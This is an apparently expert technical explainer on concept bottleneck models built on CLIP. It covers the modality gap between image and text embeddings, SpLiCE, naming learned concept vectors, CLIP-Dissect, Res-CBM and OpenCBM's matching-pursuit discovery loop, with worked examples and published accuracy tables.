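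Image embeddings and caption embeddings are also each tightly bunched. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two unrelated images and 0.51 between two unrelated captions. For another version of CLIP, Bhalla and colleagues found about 0.3 within each group and close to zero between images and captions. For vectors of length one, the average cosine similarity is roughly the squared length of their mean. The mean image embedding therefore has a length between about 0.55 and 0.69, and a typical image shares a component of that size with all the others.

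Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the encoders' random starting weights, which confine each encoder's output to its own narrow cone before training. Training then preserves the separation. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, showed that training can also create the gap. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed them altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so the two sets of embeddings overlapped at first. The sets separated almost immediately when the loss had the low "temperature" that CLIP reaches in training. A low temperature makes the loss very sensitive to small differences in similarity.

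The form of the loss helps explain why. For image i, it is

−log( exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where aᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is the temperature. Adding the same number to every similarity changes nothing, because it cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. The loss depends on which caption is closest to an image, not on how close it is. Mager and colleagues argue that the denominator even favours separation, because the encoders can make mismatched pairs less similar by moving all the images away from all the captions.

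### Writing an image as a sum of words

Bhalla and colleagues had to deal with the gap directly in SpLiCE, the method for which they built their 15,000-word vocabulary. SpLiCE describes one image at a time as a weighted sum of words, with no negative weights, and it learns no vectors.

1. Subtract the mean image embedding from the image's embedding and rescale the result to length one. Call it z. Bhalla and colleagues computed the mean from a large general collection of photographs.
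2. Subtract the mean word embedding from every word in the vocabulary, rescale, and stack the results as the columns of a matrix C.
3. Find the weights w ≥ 0 that minimise ‖C w − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁.
4. To get back an ordinary CLIP embedding, rescale C w to length one, add the mean image embedding and rescale again.

The first term in step 3 measures how far the sum of words is from the image. The second, λ times the sum of the weights, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The sum of the weights is the usual substitute for the number of words, which is too hard to minimise exactly. Matching pursuit, which adds one word at a time, is an alternative. Bhalla and colleagues chose λ so that each image got between 5 and 20 words.

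They ruled out negative weights because most concepts have no opposite. A weight of −0.3 on "tiger", for example, has no clear meaning for a picture of a kitchen. CLIP also places opposites close together. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 between a word and its antonym, and 0.87 between a word and the same word preceded by "not". Without centring, however, a sum of words with only positive weights could hardly ever produce an image embedding, because the word embeddings all lie in one cone and the image embeddings in another. Leaving out the centring made the results worse on every measure they tried.

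The reconstructed embeddings did well as replacements for the originals in zero-shot classification, which assigns an image to the class whose name is closest. Reconstructions from 20 to 35 words scored 66% on a set of scenes, compared with 67% for the originals, and 86% on a set of common objects, compared with 90%. The largest reported drop was from 92% to 83%. But the cosine similarity between the reconstructions and the original embeddings was low, often no higher than when random vectors replaced the words.

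Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly "non-semantic" noise, such as camera angle and lighting. Zero-shot accuracy can't establish that, because it depends only on how an image's embedding compares with those of the class names. Any part of the embedding at right angles to all of the class names doesn't affect accuracy, whether it is noise or a pattern nobody has put into words. Linear classifiers don't have this limitation, and they also lost at most two points on the reconstructions in two further tests. On ImageNet, however, some of the lost information was clearly semantic. Many of its classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary, so SpLiCE's residual at least sometimes contains concepts that its vocabulary lacks.

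### Why the data do not fix the nearest word

The component that all images share causes a different problem when the object to name is a learned vector. Suppose every image embedding has the form f = m + v, where m is the same for all images and v varies from image to image but is always at right angles to m. A learned vector u gives the image the score u · f. If t times m is added to u, the score becomes

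(u + t m) · f = u · f + t‖m‖².

Every image's score rises by the same amount. Standardising the scores (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) removes this shift, and a classifier with a constant term can cancel it. All values of t therefore give the same predictions and the same ranking of images. The final value of t depends partly on the vector's random starting point, so two equally accurate training runs can end with different values.

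The nearest word, however, can depend on t. For a word embedding w of length one,

cos(u + t m, w) = (u · w + t m · w) / ‖u + t m‖.

The denominator is the same for every word, so the ranking depends on u · w + t m · w. The value of t affects the order only if m · w differs between words, in which case a large t favours the words closest to m, regardless of what u responds to.

For example, suppose the images are (x, y, 0.6), with x and y spread evenly around a circle of radius 0.8, so every image has length one. The candidates are A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

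| Learned vector | Score for an image | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | x | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (x + 0.6)/√2 | 0.57 | 0.99 | B |

After standardisation, the two vectors give every image the same score, so they could not be told apart using any set of labels. A nearest-word search nevertheless gives them different names.

In this example, word B is the better name for both vectors. It scores an image 0.6x + 0.48, so it ranks the images exactly as both vectors do. Word A scores an image 0.8x + 0.6y, so it partly measures y, which neither vector does, and its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with theirs. For the first vector, the search returns A even though the bank contains B, a perfect match.

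In CLIP the shared component is not exactly constant, so different values of t are only nearly equivalent, and the data may weakly favour one of them. The words also differ in how close they are to m. When Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE on the mean image embedding, it returned "closeup", "flickr" and "posed". A learned vector that contains a lot of m would tend to match words like these, even if it separates gulls from terns. The derivation doesn't show how often this changes a name in practice.

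Snapping during training limits the damage because the classifier uses the phrase's own scores, so a badly matched phrase lowers accuracy while the vector can still move. The Mahalanobis penalty may also help. If the candidates vary little in the direction of m, it heavily penalizes movement in that direction, which keeps t near the value typical of text.

### Removing the shared component

Centring is the most direct remedy, but subtracting means is not quite enough for a learned vector. Once the mean is subtracted from the images, the part of u along m no longer affects any score, but it remains in u when the search compares u with the words. Subtracting the mean word embedding removes only what the words have in common, so in the example the third coordinates of A and B would still be 0.8 apart.

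Removing the direction m from both the learned vectors and the words eliminates the ambiguity. Dropping the third coordinate and rescaling turns both learned vectors into (1, 0), A into (0.8, 0.6) and B into (1, 0). Both learned vectors then have a cosine of 0.8 with A and 1 with B, so B is the closer match for both. SpLiCE doesn't need this step because it decomposes images, which have no arbitrary t.

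The images used to compute the mean determine what counts as shared. If they are all birds, the mean includes whatever CLIP uses to represent "bird", and subtracting the mean makes that word harder to find. This may be acceptable when the task is to tell birds apart, but not when the vector will also be used on other images. Bhalla and colleagues used a mean from varied photographs, and the words SpLiCE found in it were mostly about photography, which suggests that subtracting it removed little else.

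Closing the gap can also harm other uses of the embeddings. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes two attempts to narrow it after training, one by shifting one group of embeddings towards the other and one by deleting the few dimensions that separate the groups most. Both sometimes lowered performance. Liang and colleagues found tasks on which a wider gap helped. SpLiCE avoids most of this risk by adding the image mean back at the end.

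Retraining is the more thorough solution. Mager and colleagues changed the loss to also contrast images with other images and captions with other captions, so that training no longer pushes image and caption embeddings apart. Fine-tuning CLIP this way shrank the gap and gave higher zero-shot accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets they tried. But names found with the fine-tuned model describe its embeddings instead of the original CLIP's.

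### Keeping the vector close to a word

Another remedy is to start from a word and allow only small changes. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi, 2025) lets each concept vector move at most a distance ρ from the word where it starts. Shang and colleagues use a softer constraint. Their residual vectors start without names, and a loss pulls each vector towards its most similar candidates.

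1. Encode the concepts with CLIP, and spread the embeddings apart, because they start out bunched together.
2. Score the images on the concept vectors, set scores below a threshold to zero, and classify with a linear layer.
3. Update the linear layer and the concept vectors by gradient descent.
4. If a vector has moved further than ρ, pull it back to that distance. Rescale it to length one and return to step 2.

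ρ was 0.1 in every experiment. Between two vectors of length one, that distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995, so a vector can reach another word only if the two words' vectors were already almost identical. With the same GPT-3 concepts, the method was more accurate on four of five datasets than both Label-free CBM and a competitor based on matching pursuit. The exception was the bird dataset, for which Label-free CBM used a network trained specifically on bird photographs. The method took about 2 hours on ImageNet, while the matching-pursuit method took 33.

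The limit clearly constrained the vectors on at least one dataset, ImageNet. They moved by 0.097 on average there, so nearly all must have ended close to the maximum of 0.1. On the other datasets, the average was between 0.041 and 0.062.

A vector could also stay close to a word and keep its name, yet behave quite differently from the word. Moving a vector by 0.1 can change its score for an image by as much as 0.1, and in one demonstration Yan and colleagues corrected wrong bird predictions by changing a single CLIP score by just 0.03. The limit also doesn't bound the distance to the word's original embedding, because the starting points are the embeddings after spreading.

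Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi prove that in an idealised setting their method brings the vectors steadily closer to the true concepts while the error falls to zero. The proof assumes that each concept has a true vector, that these vectors are all at right angles to one another, and that the starting points are already close to them. CLIP's word embeddings are far from being at right angles to one another, which is why the spreading step is needed.

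### Comparing scores instead of vectors

The ambiguity affects where a vector lies but not how it ranks images, so comparing a vector's scores with a word's scores across many images avoids the problem. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) did this for single neurons in image networks, and the same procedure works for anything that assigns a number to each image, including a learned vector.

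1. Choose a set of probe images, which need no labels, and a list of words.
2. Compute CLIP's similarity between every image and every word. Each word now has a column of scores, one per image.
3. Record how strongly the neuron responds to each image.
4. Compare the neuron's responses with each word's column, and return the word that matches best.

Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of a network trained on ImageNet, where each neuron stands for one class and the correct name is known. The result depended heavily on how they compared the two columns in step 4.

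| Comparison | Correct names, ImageNet probe images | Correct names, CIFAR-100 probe images | Average over four probe sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine similarity | 15.9% | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Agreement in ranking | 89.8% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Fit to the top images (WPMI) | 87.0% | 23.8% | 61.2% |
| Weighted fit to the top images (SoftWPMI) | 95.0% | 46.2% | 76.8% |

Plain cosine similarity probably fails because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. The best measure, SoftWPMI, uses only the 100 images that activate it most:

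score(word) = Σ log(1 + p(x) · (q(word | x) − 1)) − log q(word).

Here q(word | x) is the share CLIP assigns to the word for image x, where the shares of all the words sum to one. The weight p(x) falls from 0.998 for the image with the strongest response to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest, so they add nothing to the sum. Because p(x) is below 1 even for the top images, a single one that doesn't fit a word cannot rule it out. The last term, q(word), is the word's average fit to the top images of all the neurons, so it penalises words that fit almost any image.

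This formula uses only the order of the responses. Adding a multiple of m to a learned vector doesn't change that order, so both vectors in the example would get the same name.

A drawback of this method is that the name depends on the probe images. The share of correct names fell from 95% to 46% when small photographs from CIFAR-100 replaced those from ImageNet. The method also cannot distinguish two words whose scores rise and fall together across the probe images. For example, if every probe image of a gull also shows the sea, "gull" and "sea" may match a vector about equally well.

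The final layer is an easy case because each of its neurons is trained to detect something that has a name. Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons to be a good match. They note that some neurons may respond to several things, or to something no single word describes.

The method can find the right name when no probe image shows the thing named. Using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, it correctly named 22 of 59 bird neurons, including those for the little blue heron and the great white heron. The top images for these two included dolphins and dinosaurs. This works because CLIP's scores for "heron" vary in a recognisable way even across pictures without herons. A close match between two sets of scores therefore does not prove that the images contain what the word describes.

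## Replacing residual vectors with named concepts one at a time: Res-CBM (2024)

Res-CBM, which Shang and colleagues published in April 2024, begins with an ordinary list of concept words and adds a few unnamed vectors that learn what the list fails to capture. It then replaces these vectors one at a time with new ones that training keeps close to words from a larger candidate bank. Res-CBM can add missing words to any existing list, whereas the earlier methods chose a whole list at once.

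### The two word banks

Shang and colleagues use a small example to explain what makes a good concept. "Black" and "furry" are enough to separate polar bears, brown bears, computers and air conditioners, if brown bears count as black and air conditioners as white. "Black animal with fur" would add nothing, because the two concepts already cover it. "Helarctos", the genus of the sun bear, would be a poor choice because CLIP may not have learned what it looks like. Adding televisions as a class would require another concept, because televisions and computers are both black and not furry. Shang and colleagues suggest "Internet", which is an odd choice for an image classifier because a photograph of a computer doesn't show whether it is online.

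They therefore prefer short, common words, like the scene-graph nouns and adjectives in their candidate bank. The base bank, which holds the concepts the model starts with, is a subset of that bank:

base = (general library ∩ candidates) ∪ (ConceptNet terms ∩ candidates).

The general library is an existing list of everyday visual concepts. The ConceptNet terms are those linked to the class names by the five relations that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used. A term that never appears in the scene graphs drops out, even if it suits the classes well. This leaves 237 words for CIFAR-10, 372 for CIFAR-100 and 177 for the 200 bird species. ConceptNet has little on bird species, so most of those 177 words probably come from the general library.

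### Fitting vectors to what the words miss

The unnamed part of the model consists of D residual vectors, the rows of the matrix U, which start at random values. As before, the class scores are A W f + B U f, where W holds the word embeddings, which never change, and A and B hold the class weights. Training makes two passes for each batch of 256 images.

1. Compute the class scores from the words alone, A W f. Update A to lower the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class.
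2. Hold A fixed and compute the full scores, A W f + B U f. Update B and U to lower the same loss.

Both passes also penalise complex class weights. Res-CBM uses cosine similarities instead of dot products as scores, and standardises them for each concept so that extreme values from an unnamed vector cannot dominate.

The order of the passes matters because A is trained as though the residual vectors did not exist. If everything were trained together, the residual vectors could encode information that the words can already express. In the second pass, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. If the words already give an image's correct class a probability of 99%, the gradient is only −0.01, so B and U learn mainly from images that are classified poorly using the words alone.

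PCBM-h also freezes its concept classifier before fitting a residual, but its residual takes the whole embedding as input. Res-CBM's residual vectors are no more restrictive than this when there are at least as many vectors as classes. For CIFAR-10, Res-CBM uses ten vectors for ten classes. A residual classifier R for ten classes has ten rows, so the vectors can reproduce it exactly by setting U = R and letting each class use one vector. For CIFAR-100, Res-CBM uses 15 vectors for 100 classes, which does restrict the residual.

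Shang and colleagues also attached residual vectors to Label-free CBM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with the number of vectors and levelled off at about 15. In a ten-class problem, vectors beyond the tenth cannot express anything new, so the gains after that point probably came from easier training.

### Adding a named vector

Once the residual vectors have learned, the second stage adds named concepts one at a time.

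1. Create a new vector v. Start it at the mean of the base words' embeddings, plus some random noise.
2. Delete one of the residual vectors, together with its class weights.
3. Give v a starting weight for each class, equal to the cosine similarity between v and the embedding of the class name.
4. In the first pass over each batch, compute class scores from the base words and v, without the residual vectors. Update v, its class weights and A.
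5. In the second pass, hold all of these fixed and add the remaining residual vectors to the scores. Update those vectors and their class weights.
6. When training is finished, keep v in the concept bank and return to step 1, until no residual vectors are left.

The loss in step 4 contains an extra term that keeps v near the candidate words:

L = cross-entropy + α · [1 − (1/M) Σ cos(v, w)] + penalty on the class weights.

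The sum runs over the M candidates w currently closest to v. Shang and colleagues set M to 5 and α to 0.1.

Step 1 starts v at the mean of the base bank, which puts it among the text embeddings and speeds up training. Res-CBM uses the mean because a vector that started too close to some candidate might settle there immediately. The starting weights in step 3 probably help keep training stable. An average of many words is about equally similar to every class name, so v at first adds nearly the same amount to every class's score, which hardly changes the predicted probabilities.

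All images share a component, and the labels barely constrain how much of it v contains. The pull towards the candidates also helps to determine that amount.

### Why five candidates

If M is 1, the extra term is lowest when v coincides with a word. Once v is close to one word, it can only reach a better one by first moving away, which raises the loss. Shang and colleagues found that vectors tended to get stuck this way.

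With M = 5, v has more room to move. Suppose its five closest candidates have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one another. If v lies exactly on one of them, its average similarity to the five is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.84, so the term in square brackets is 0.16. If v points along the average of the five, its similarity to each is √0.84, or about 0.92, and the term falls to 0.08. The term therefore pulls v towards a point between the words, but v can still move within the group to reduce the cross-entropy.

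Shang and colleagues write that the cross-entropy determines which of the five words v converges to. It can determine which word is nearest, but neither part of the loss has to be lowest exactly at a word, so v will usually end up near several of them.

A larger M brings in words that are less related to each other, and the set of closest words keeps changing as v moves. In the tests, vectors with a large M moved back and forth between concepts, and both accuracy and their similarity to the nearest word fell. If M covered the whole bank, v would be pulled towards the bank's average rather than towards any particular word.

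The weight α involves a similar compromise. A low α left the vectors far from every candidate and made accuracy worse. When α was high, the vectors settled on words that satisfied the similarity term, and the search missed others that would have been more useful. The best results came with α = 0.1.

### What the residual vectors contribute to the names

In the published equations, the residual vectors do not affect the words chosen in the second stage, although Shang and colleagues describe this stage as translating the vectors into words.

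The new vector v starts from the average word, not from the residual vector it replaces. It is trained only in the first pass, which leaves out the residual vectors. The second pass includes them but keeps v fixed. Deleting all of them before step 1 would therefore leave v's training unchanged, apart from random variation, and v does not depend on which one step 2 removes.

The new vector v is instead trained to improve the existing word list as much as the similarity term allows. This is a sensible goal, but it means that a name for v is not a translation of any particular residual vector. The new vector should still often resemble something in the residual, since both make up for the same errors. The residual vectors also provide an estimate of how much accuracy there is to recover and how many concepts might need to be added.

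The implementation may differ from the equations. Shang and colleagues explain the small value of α by saying that the cross-entropy is already low once the residual vectors have filled the gaps, which would be true if the first pass included those vectors.

In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) call the effectiveness of the residual structure an open question. Running the second stage with and without the residual vectors would show whether they help to find the names, and whether the first stage is worth running.

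### Accuracy on CIFAR

Res-CBM came closer to the linear probe than the other concept models did on both CIFAR datasets. All the models in this comparison used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.8858 | none | 0.6995 | none |
| ConceptNet words | 0.8044 | 175 | 0.5379 | 440 |
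| The same words plus a residual classifier (PCBM-h) | 0.8757 | 175 | 0.6683 | 440 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.8677 | 143 | 0.6745 | 892 |
| LaBo, 20 phrases per class | 0.8669 | 200 | 0.6736 | 2,000 |
| LaBo, 30 phrases per class | 0.8752 | 300 | not reported | not reported |
| Res-CBM | 0.8803 | 237 + 10 | 0.6791 | 372 + 15 |

Res-CBM leads Label-free CBM and LaBo by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Shang and colleagues gave LaBo at most 30 phrases per class, fewer than its default of 50, and replaced its classifier with the one they used for the other methods. The methods differ more in how many concepts they use. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM needed 387 concepts, while Label-free CBM used 892 and LaBo used 2,000.

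The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about the names, because without the similarity term the ten learned vectors could match the probe without using words. CIFAR-100 is a harder test because it has only 15 vectors for 100 classes.

### Before and after the new concepts

Shang and colleagues measured what the added concepts contribute by testing the model on the birds and on the five parts of LAD, a collection of photographs with annotated attributes. They added 30 concepts in each case. The supervised model in the table is a concept bottleneck that learned its concepts from the human annotations, using the same frozen image encoder.

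| Dataset | Base words | Accuracy with base words | Accuracy after 30 additions | Supervised bottleneck | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 229 | 0.7897 | 0.8979 | 0.8964 | 0.9432 |
| Electronics | 204 | 0.7709 | 0.8045 | 0.7826 | 0.8661 |
| Fruit | 197 | 0.4356 | 0.6624 | 0.5535 | 0.7393 |
| Hairstyles | 162 | 0.1429 | 0.3862 | 0.3388 | 0.4924 |
| Vehicles | 242 | 0.7548 | 0.8301 | 0.7907 | 0.8671 |
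| Birds | 177 | 0.5987 | 0.6243 | 0.6513 | 0.7214 |

The published mean rises from 0.5812 to 0.7009, although the six starting figures average 0.5821. On fruit, the added concepts closed about three quarters of the gap to the linear probe. The final model beat the supervised bottleneck on all five parts of LAD, though by only 0.15 points on animals. It needed no attribute labels.

The exception was the bird dataset, where adding thirty concepts raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, closing about a fifth of the gap, and left the model less accurate than the supervised one. Everyday nouns and adjectives probably don't capture the small differences between species, whereas the bird annotations include details such as beak shape.

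These gains don't show how much finding the right words helps, because 30 new directions of almost any kind would give the classifier more information. The comparison would be more informative if it included two more models, one with 30 randomly drawn candidate concepts and one with 30 vectors trained without the similarity term.

### "Nectar" and "rough"

With the base bank for animals, the model could not distinguish some images of dragonflies from honeybees. It classified them correctly after the method added the concept "nectar". With the base bank for fruit, the model confused some peaches with hawthorns until the method added "rough".

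Shang and colleagues explain "nectar" by noting that honeybees gather it from the centre of flowers. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the vector more likely responds to flowers, or to an insect sitting on one. This would help on typical pictures of bees but might fail for a bee on a wall or a dragonfly on a blossom. "Rough" is more likely to describe what its vector detects, because it names a visible texture, and hawthorns do have a rougher surface than peaches.

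Correcting the predictions doesn't show what either vector measures. A simple check would be to see whether photographs of flowers without bees score highly on "nectar". These words are also only two of the 60 concepts that the method added to these datasets.

### An efficiency score based on letters

Shang and colleagues wanted to reward models that classify well with a short list of simple words. They defined concept utilisation efficiency as

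CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average number of letters per concept).

For Res-CBM on CIFAR-10, this is 10,000 × 0.8803 / (247 × 7) = 5.09. Label-free CBM scores 5.06, and the plain ConceptNet model scores 5.11 even though it is almost eight points less accurate. The differences are larger on CIFAR-100, where Res-CBM scores 2.54, the ConceptNet model 1.36 and Label-free CBM 0.63.

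Shang and colleagues count letters because compound and technical concepts tend to have longer names. They point out that counting only concepts would favour "green leaf" over the separate concepts "green" and "leaf", and that common words such as "dog" are usually shorter than rare ones such as "canidae".

This is a rough tendency at best. "Feathers" has more than twice as many letters as "fur" but is no harder to recognise. Translating a list into German would change its score without changing the classifier. Counting words avoids part of the problem, and Res-CBM ranks first on both datasets by that measure.

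The larger flaw, in both versions, is that very short concept lists score highest however poorly the model performs, because accuracy cannot exceed 1 while the denominator can shrink almost to nothing. A model with a single three-letter concept that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 would have a CUE of 10,000 × 0.1 / 3 = 333, about 65 times that of Res-CBM. The score is only useful for comparing models of similar accuracy, and even then it does not test whether the names are correct.

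There is a more general argument for short lists. If each concept is either present or absent, log₂ n concepts are enough to tell n classes apart, so seven could be enough for 100 classes. Shang and colleagues use this as a lower limit on the number of concepts. Their upper limit is the dimension of the embedding, because with more concepts than that, the scores can reproduce the entire embedding. But seven concepts are enough only if they give each class a different combination, and most divisions of the classes that would do this have no name.

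### The word or the learned vector

The meaning of "nectar" in an explanation depends on which vector produces the score. If the model uses the text embedding of "nectar", the score is CLIP's estimate of how well the word fits the image. If the model keeps the learned vector v, "nectar" is only the closest available label for v.

In the equations, the model keeps v and never replaces it with the embedding of its nearest word. It adds v to the concept bank and scores each image on the new concept by the image's similarity to v.

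The ablation of α suggests the opposite. Accuracy fell when the pull towards the candidates was weak, and Shang and colleagues compared the result to choosing concepts at random. If the model kept the learned vectors, a weaker pull should have let them fit the labels more freely, and accuracy should have stayed the same or improved. The drop makes more sense if Shang and colleagues replaced each vector with a word before measuring accuracy, because a vector far from every candidate would then receive an almost arbitrary word. This evidence isn't conclusive, since freer vectors might also have trained badly or fitted the training images too closely.

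So the more literal reading of the paper is that Res-CBM uses the learned vector, though the paper doesn't rule out that the implementation swaps in the word's embedding. Shang's GitHub account, HelloSCM, lists a public repository for Res-CBM, so one could test the difference by replacing every v with its nearest word's embedding, retraining the class weights and measuring the accuracy again. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports that accuracy.

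The distance between v and its word could be large. In the example with five candidates, a vector at their average has a similarity of 0.92 to each and a distance of 0.41 from each, about four times the limit of 0.1 in the constrained method of Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi. Using the word's scores with the class weights learned for v could therefore change many predictions, so a fair test would have to retrain those weights.

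Even badly chosen words shouldn't make a retrained model much worse than the base words alone, so the gap between the results before and after the additions is roughly the most a swap could lose. That gap is about 12 points on average over the six datasets, 2.6 on the birds and 24 on the hairstyles.

Evidence from other methods suggests that some loss is likely. Kolek and colleagues lost up to 4.7 points by snapping vectors to phrases, even though they did it throughout training. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their own model that replaced the learned vectors with captions of training images. Its accuracy was 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and 60.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.0% and 68.4% for the learned vectors. This replacement is harsher than Res-CBM's, because they did not choose the captions to match the vectors.

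### Results with a larger CLIP

Res-CBM's lead over LaBo did not hold up in a broader comparison from 2026. *Concepts from Representations*, which introduces a competing method, reports results on 11 datasets with ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP. The table shows the average and the results for six of the datasets, in percent.

| Dataset | Res-CBM | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 83.39 | 85.72 | 87.38 |
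| CIFAR-10 | 97.77 | 97.75 | 98.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.01 | 86.04 | 87.48 |
| Satellite images | 91.67 | 91.22 | 94.98 |
| Birds | 79.27 | 81.90 | 84.54 |
| Skin lesions | 75.72 | 81.39 | 83.18 |
| Aircraft models | 54.67 | 61.42 | 64.03 |

LaBo was more accurate than Res-CBM on nine of the 11 datasets. Res-CBM was slightly more accurate on the satellite images and about as accurate on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was lowest relative to the probe's on aircraft and skin lesions, where the classes differ in ways that common nouns and adjectives hardly describe.

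The reversal may be due more to the number of concepts than to their quality. Liu and colleagues list the same average of 85.72 for LaBo, so both papers probably took it from LaBo's original results. By default, LaBo uses 5,000 phrases for CIFAR-100, far more than the 768 dimensions of this CLIP model's embeddings, so its accuracy on that dataset probably depends little on whether the phrases are well chosen. Shang and colleagues had compared Res-CBM with versions of LaBo that used far fewer phrases.

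The linear probe also has an advantage, because its figures come from the LaBo paper, where it uses image features from before CLIP projects them into the space shared by images and text. That projection may lose some of the information the probe uses, which no choice of words could then recover.

### Specialist classes and running time

Experiments with few training images point to the same weakness on specialist classes. With one to eight labelled images per class, Res-CBM beat the linear probe on datasets of common objects. On fine-grained datasets, it led only when images were extremely scarce, and the probe overtook it as more were added, most clearly on flowers and birds. Shang and colleagues attribute the initial lead to the human knowledge in the concepts, and say Res-CBM then fell behind because common words cannot express subtle differences.

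They suggest a specialised candidate bank for such datasets but admit that building one remains difficult. Liu and colleagues similarly criticise the method for being unable to learn concepts outside its bank. Strictly, a learned vector can move away from the listed words if the classification loss is strong enough, but its name would still have to come from the list.

Shang and colleagues also acknowledge that running time is a limitation. Every new concept requires its own round of training, so the bird dataset needs 30 rounds, one after another. They hope to make the similarity search faster and to find several concepts in parallel. Adding concepts one at a time also makes the result depend on the order in which they are found. The published loss updates only the newest vector, so an early concept stays in the bank even if later ones make it redundant.

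## Naming what is left of a classifier's weights: OpenCBM and matching pursuit (2024)

Tan and colleagues published OpenCBM in August 2024, four months after Res-CBM appeared. Res-CBM trains new vectors to fill the gaps in a word list. OpenCBM instead trains an ordinary classifier without any words, rebuilds each class's weights from word embeddings, and then looks for words that match the remainder. People can therefore choose the words after training. For example, someone who wonders whether a bird classifier uses the belly can add phrases about bellies and recompute the coefficients without retraining the network.

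### A classifier in CLIP's space

Word embeddings can describe a classifier's weights only if both are in the same space. The simplest way to do this is to train the classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, but a linear probe on them classified only 75.5% of the bird images correctly. Tan and colleagues wanted an encoder better suited to birds, so they trained a new one and pulled its output towards CLIP's space.

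1. Run all the training images of a class through CLIP's image encoder and average the embeddings. This average is the class's prototype.
2. Take ResNet18, a fairly small image network already trained on ImageNet, and add a linear layer so that its output g(x) has as many dimensions as CLIP's embeddings.
3. Train this encoder together with a linear classifier. The loss is the cross-entropy minus five times the cosine similarity between g(x) and the prototype of the image's class.

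Pulling each image towards its own CLIP embedding would also copy CLIP's mistakes, such as placing a photograph of one species among those of another. With a weight of 1 on the similarity term, image-by-image alignment reached 79.8% accuracy and prototype alignment reached 81.8%. Raising the weight to 5 increased the accuracy of prototype alignment to 83.3%.

The classifier now has a weight vector vₖ for each class k. Given any list of words with embeddings t₁ to tₙ, OpenCBM rebuilds vₖ from them by least squares, which leaves the residual weights rₖ as a remainder. For an image with features g, the class score is

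g · vₖ = aₖ₁(g · t₁) + … + aₖₙ(g · tₙ) + g · rₖ.

This is exactly the original classifier, and dropping the last term leaves a concept bottleneck that uses only the chosen words. If rₖ is large, the list is missing something, and a second procedure searches for it.

### The discovery loop

The search works on one class at a time and needs a bank of candidate terms, such as those in ConceptNet or a list from a language model.

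1. Compute the cosine similarity between rₖ and every candidate, and take the word t with the largest absolute value.
2. Find the number a that makes rₖ − a t as short as possible. If t has length one, a = rₖ · t.
3. Replace rₖ with rₖ − a t. Move t from the candidate bank to the list of missing concepts.
4. Stop if the squared length of rₖ is below a threshold ε or the bank is empty. Otherwise return to step 1.

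This is matching pursuit, a greedy method that explains a vector by repeatedly taking the dictionary entry closest to the remainder, the part still unexplained. Each round removes a fraction cos² of the remainder's squared length, where cos is the cosine between the chosen word and the remainder. A word with a cosine of 0.9 therefore removes 81% of the squared length, and a word with a cosine of 0.1 removes 1%.

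Suppose the remainder is (1, 1, −0.5), and the candidates are "yellow" = (1, 0, 0), "striped" = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "forest" = (0, 0, 1). The remainder's squared length starts at 2.25.

| Round | Remainder at the start | Cosine with "yellow" | Cosine with "striped" | Cosine with "forest" | Word and scalar | Squared length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, −0.5) | 0.67 | 0.93 | −0.33 | "striped", 1.4 | 0.29 |
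| 2 | (0.16, −0.12, −0.5) | 0.30 | used | −0.93 | "forest", −0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.16, −0.12, 0) | 0.80 | used | used | "yellow", 0.16 | 0.0144 |

With ε = 0.05, the loop stops after two words. It doesn't select "yellow", the second-best match for the original vector, because "striped" had already accounted for most of the overlap between "yellow" and that vector.

With a smaller ε, the loop runs out of words and leaves a remainder of (0, −0.12, 0), although the three words together could rebuild the vector exactly. "Yellow" and "striped" overlap, so adding "yellow" makes the scalar for "striped" slightly wrong, and the loop cannot return to a word it has deleted. Standard matching pursuit keeps used words available, so here it would alternate between "striped" and "yellow", and each further round would multiply the remainder's length by 0.6.

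The user's own concepts have the same problem. rₖ starts at right angles to all of them, but subtracting a new word that overlaps with them brings back parts that they could have explained. OpenCBM can recompute every coefficient once the list is complete, but this doesn't change which words the loop chose.

### Refitting after every word

Orthogonal matching pursuit (1993) removes this flaw by refitting all the coefficients each time it adds a word. In the example, the first two rounds stay the same because "striped" and "forest" are at right angles. In the third round, the refit gives 0.25 × "yellow" + 1.25 × "striped" − 0.5 × "forest", which is exactly the original vector. After every round, the remainder is at right angles to all the words chosen so far, so the method never needs to pick a word twice.

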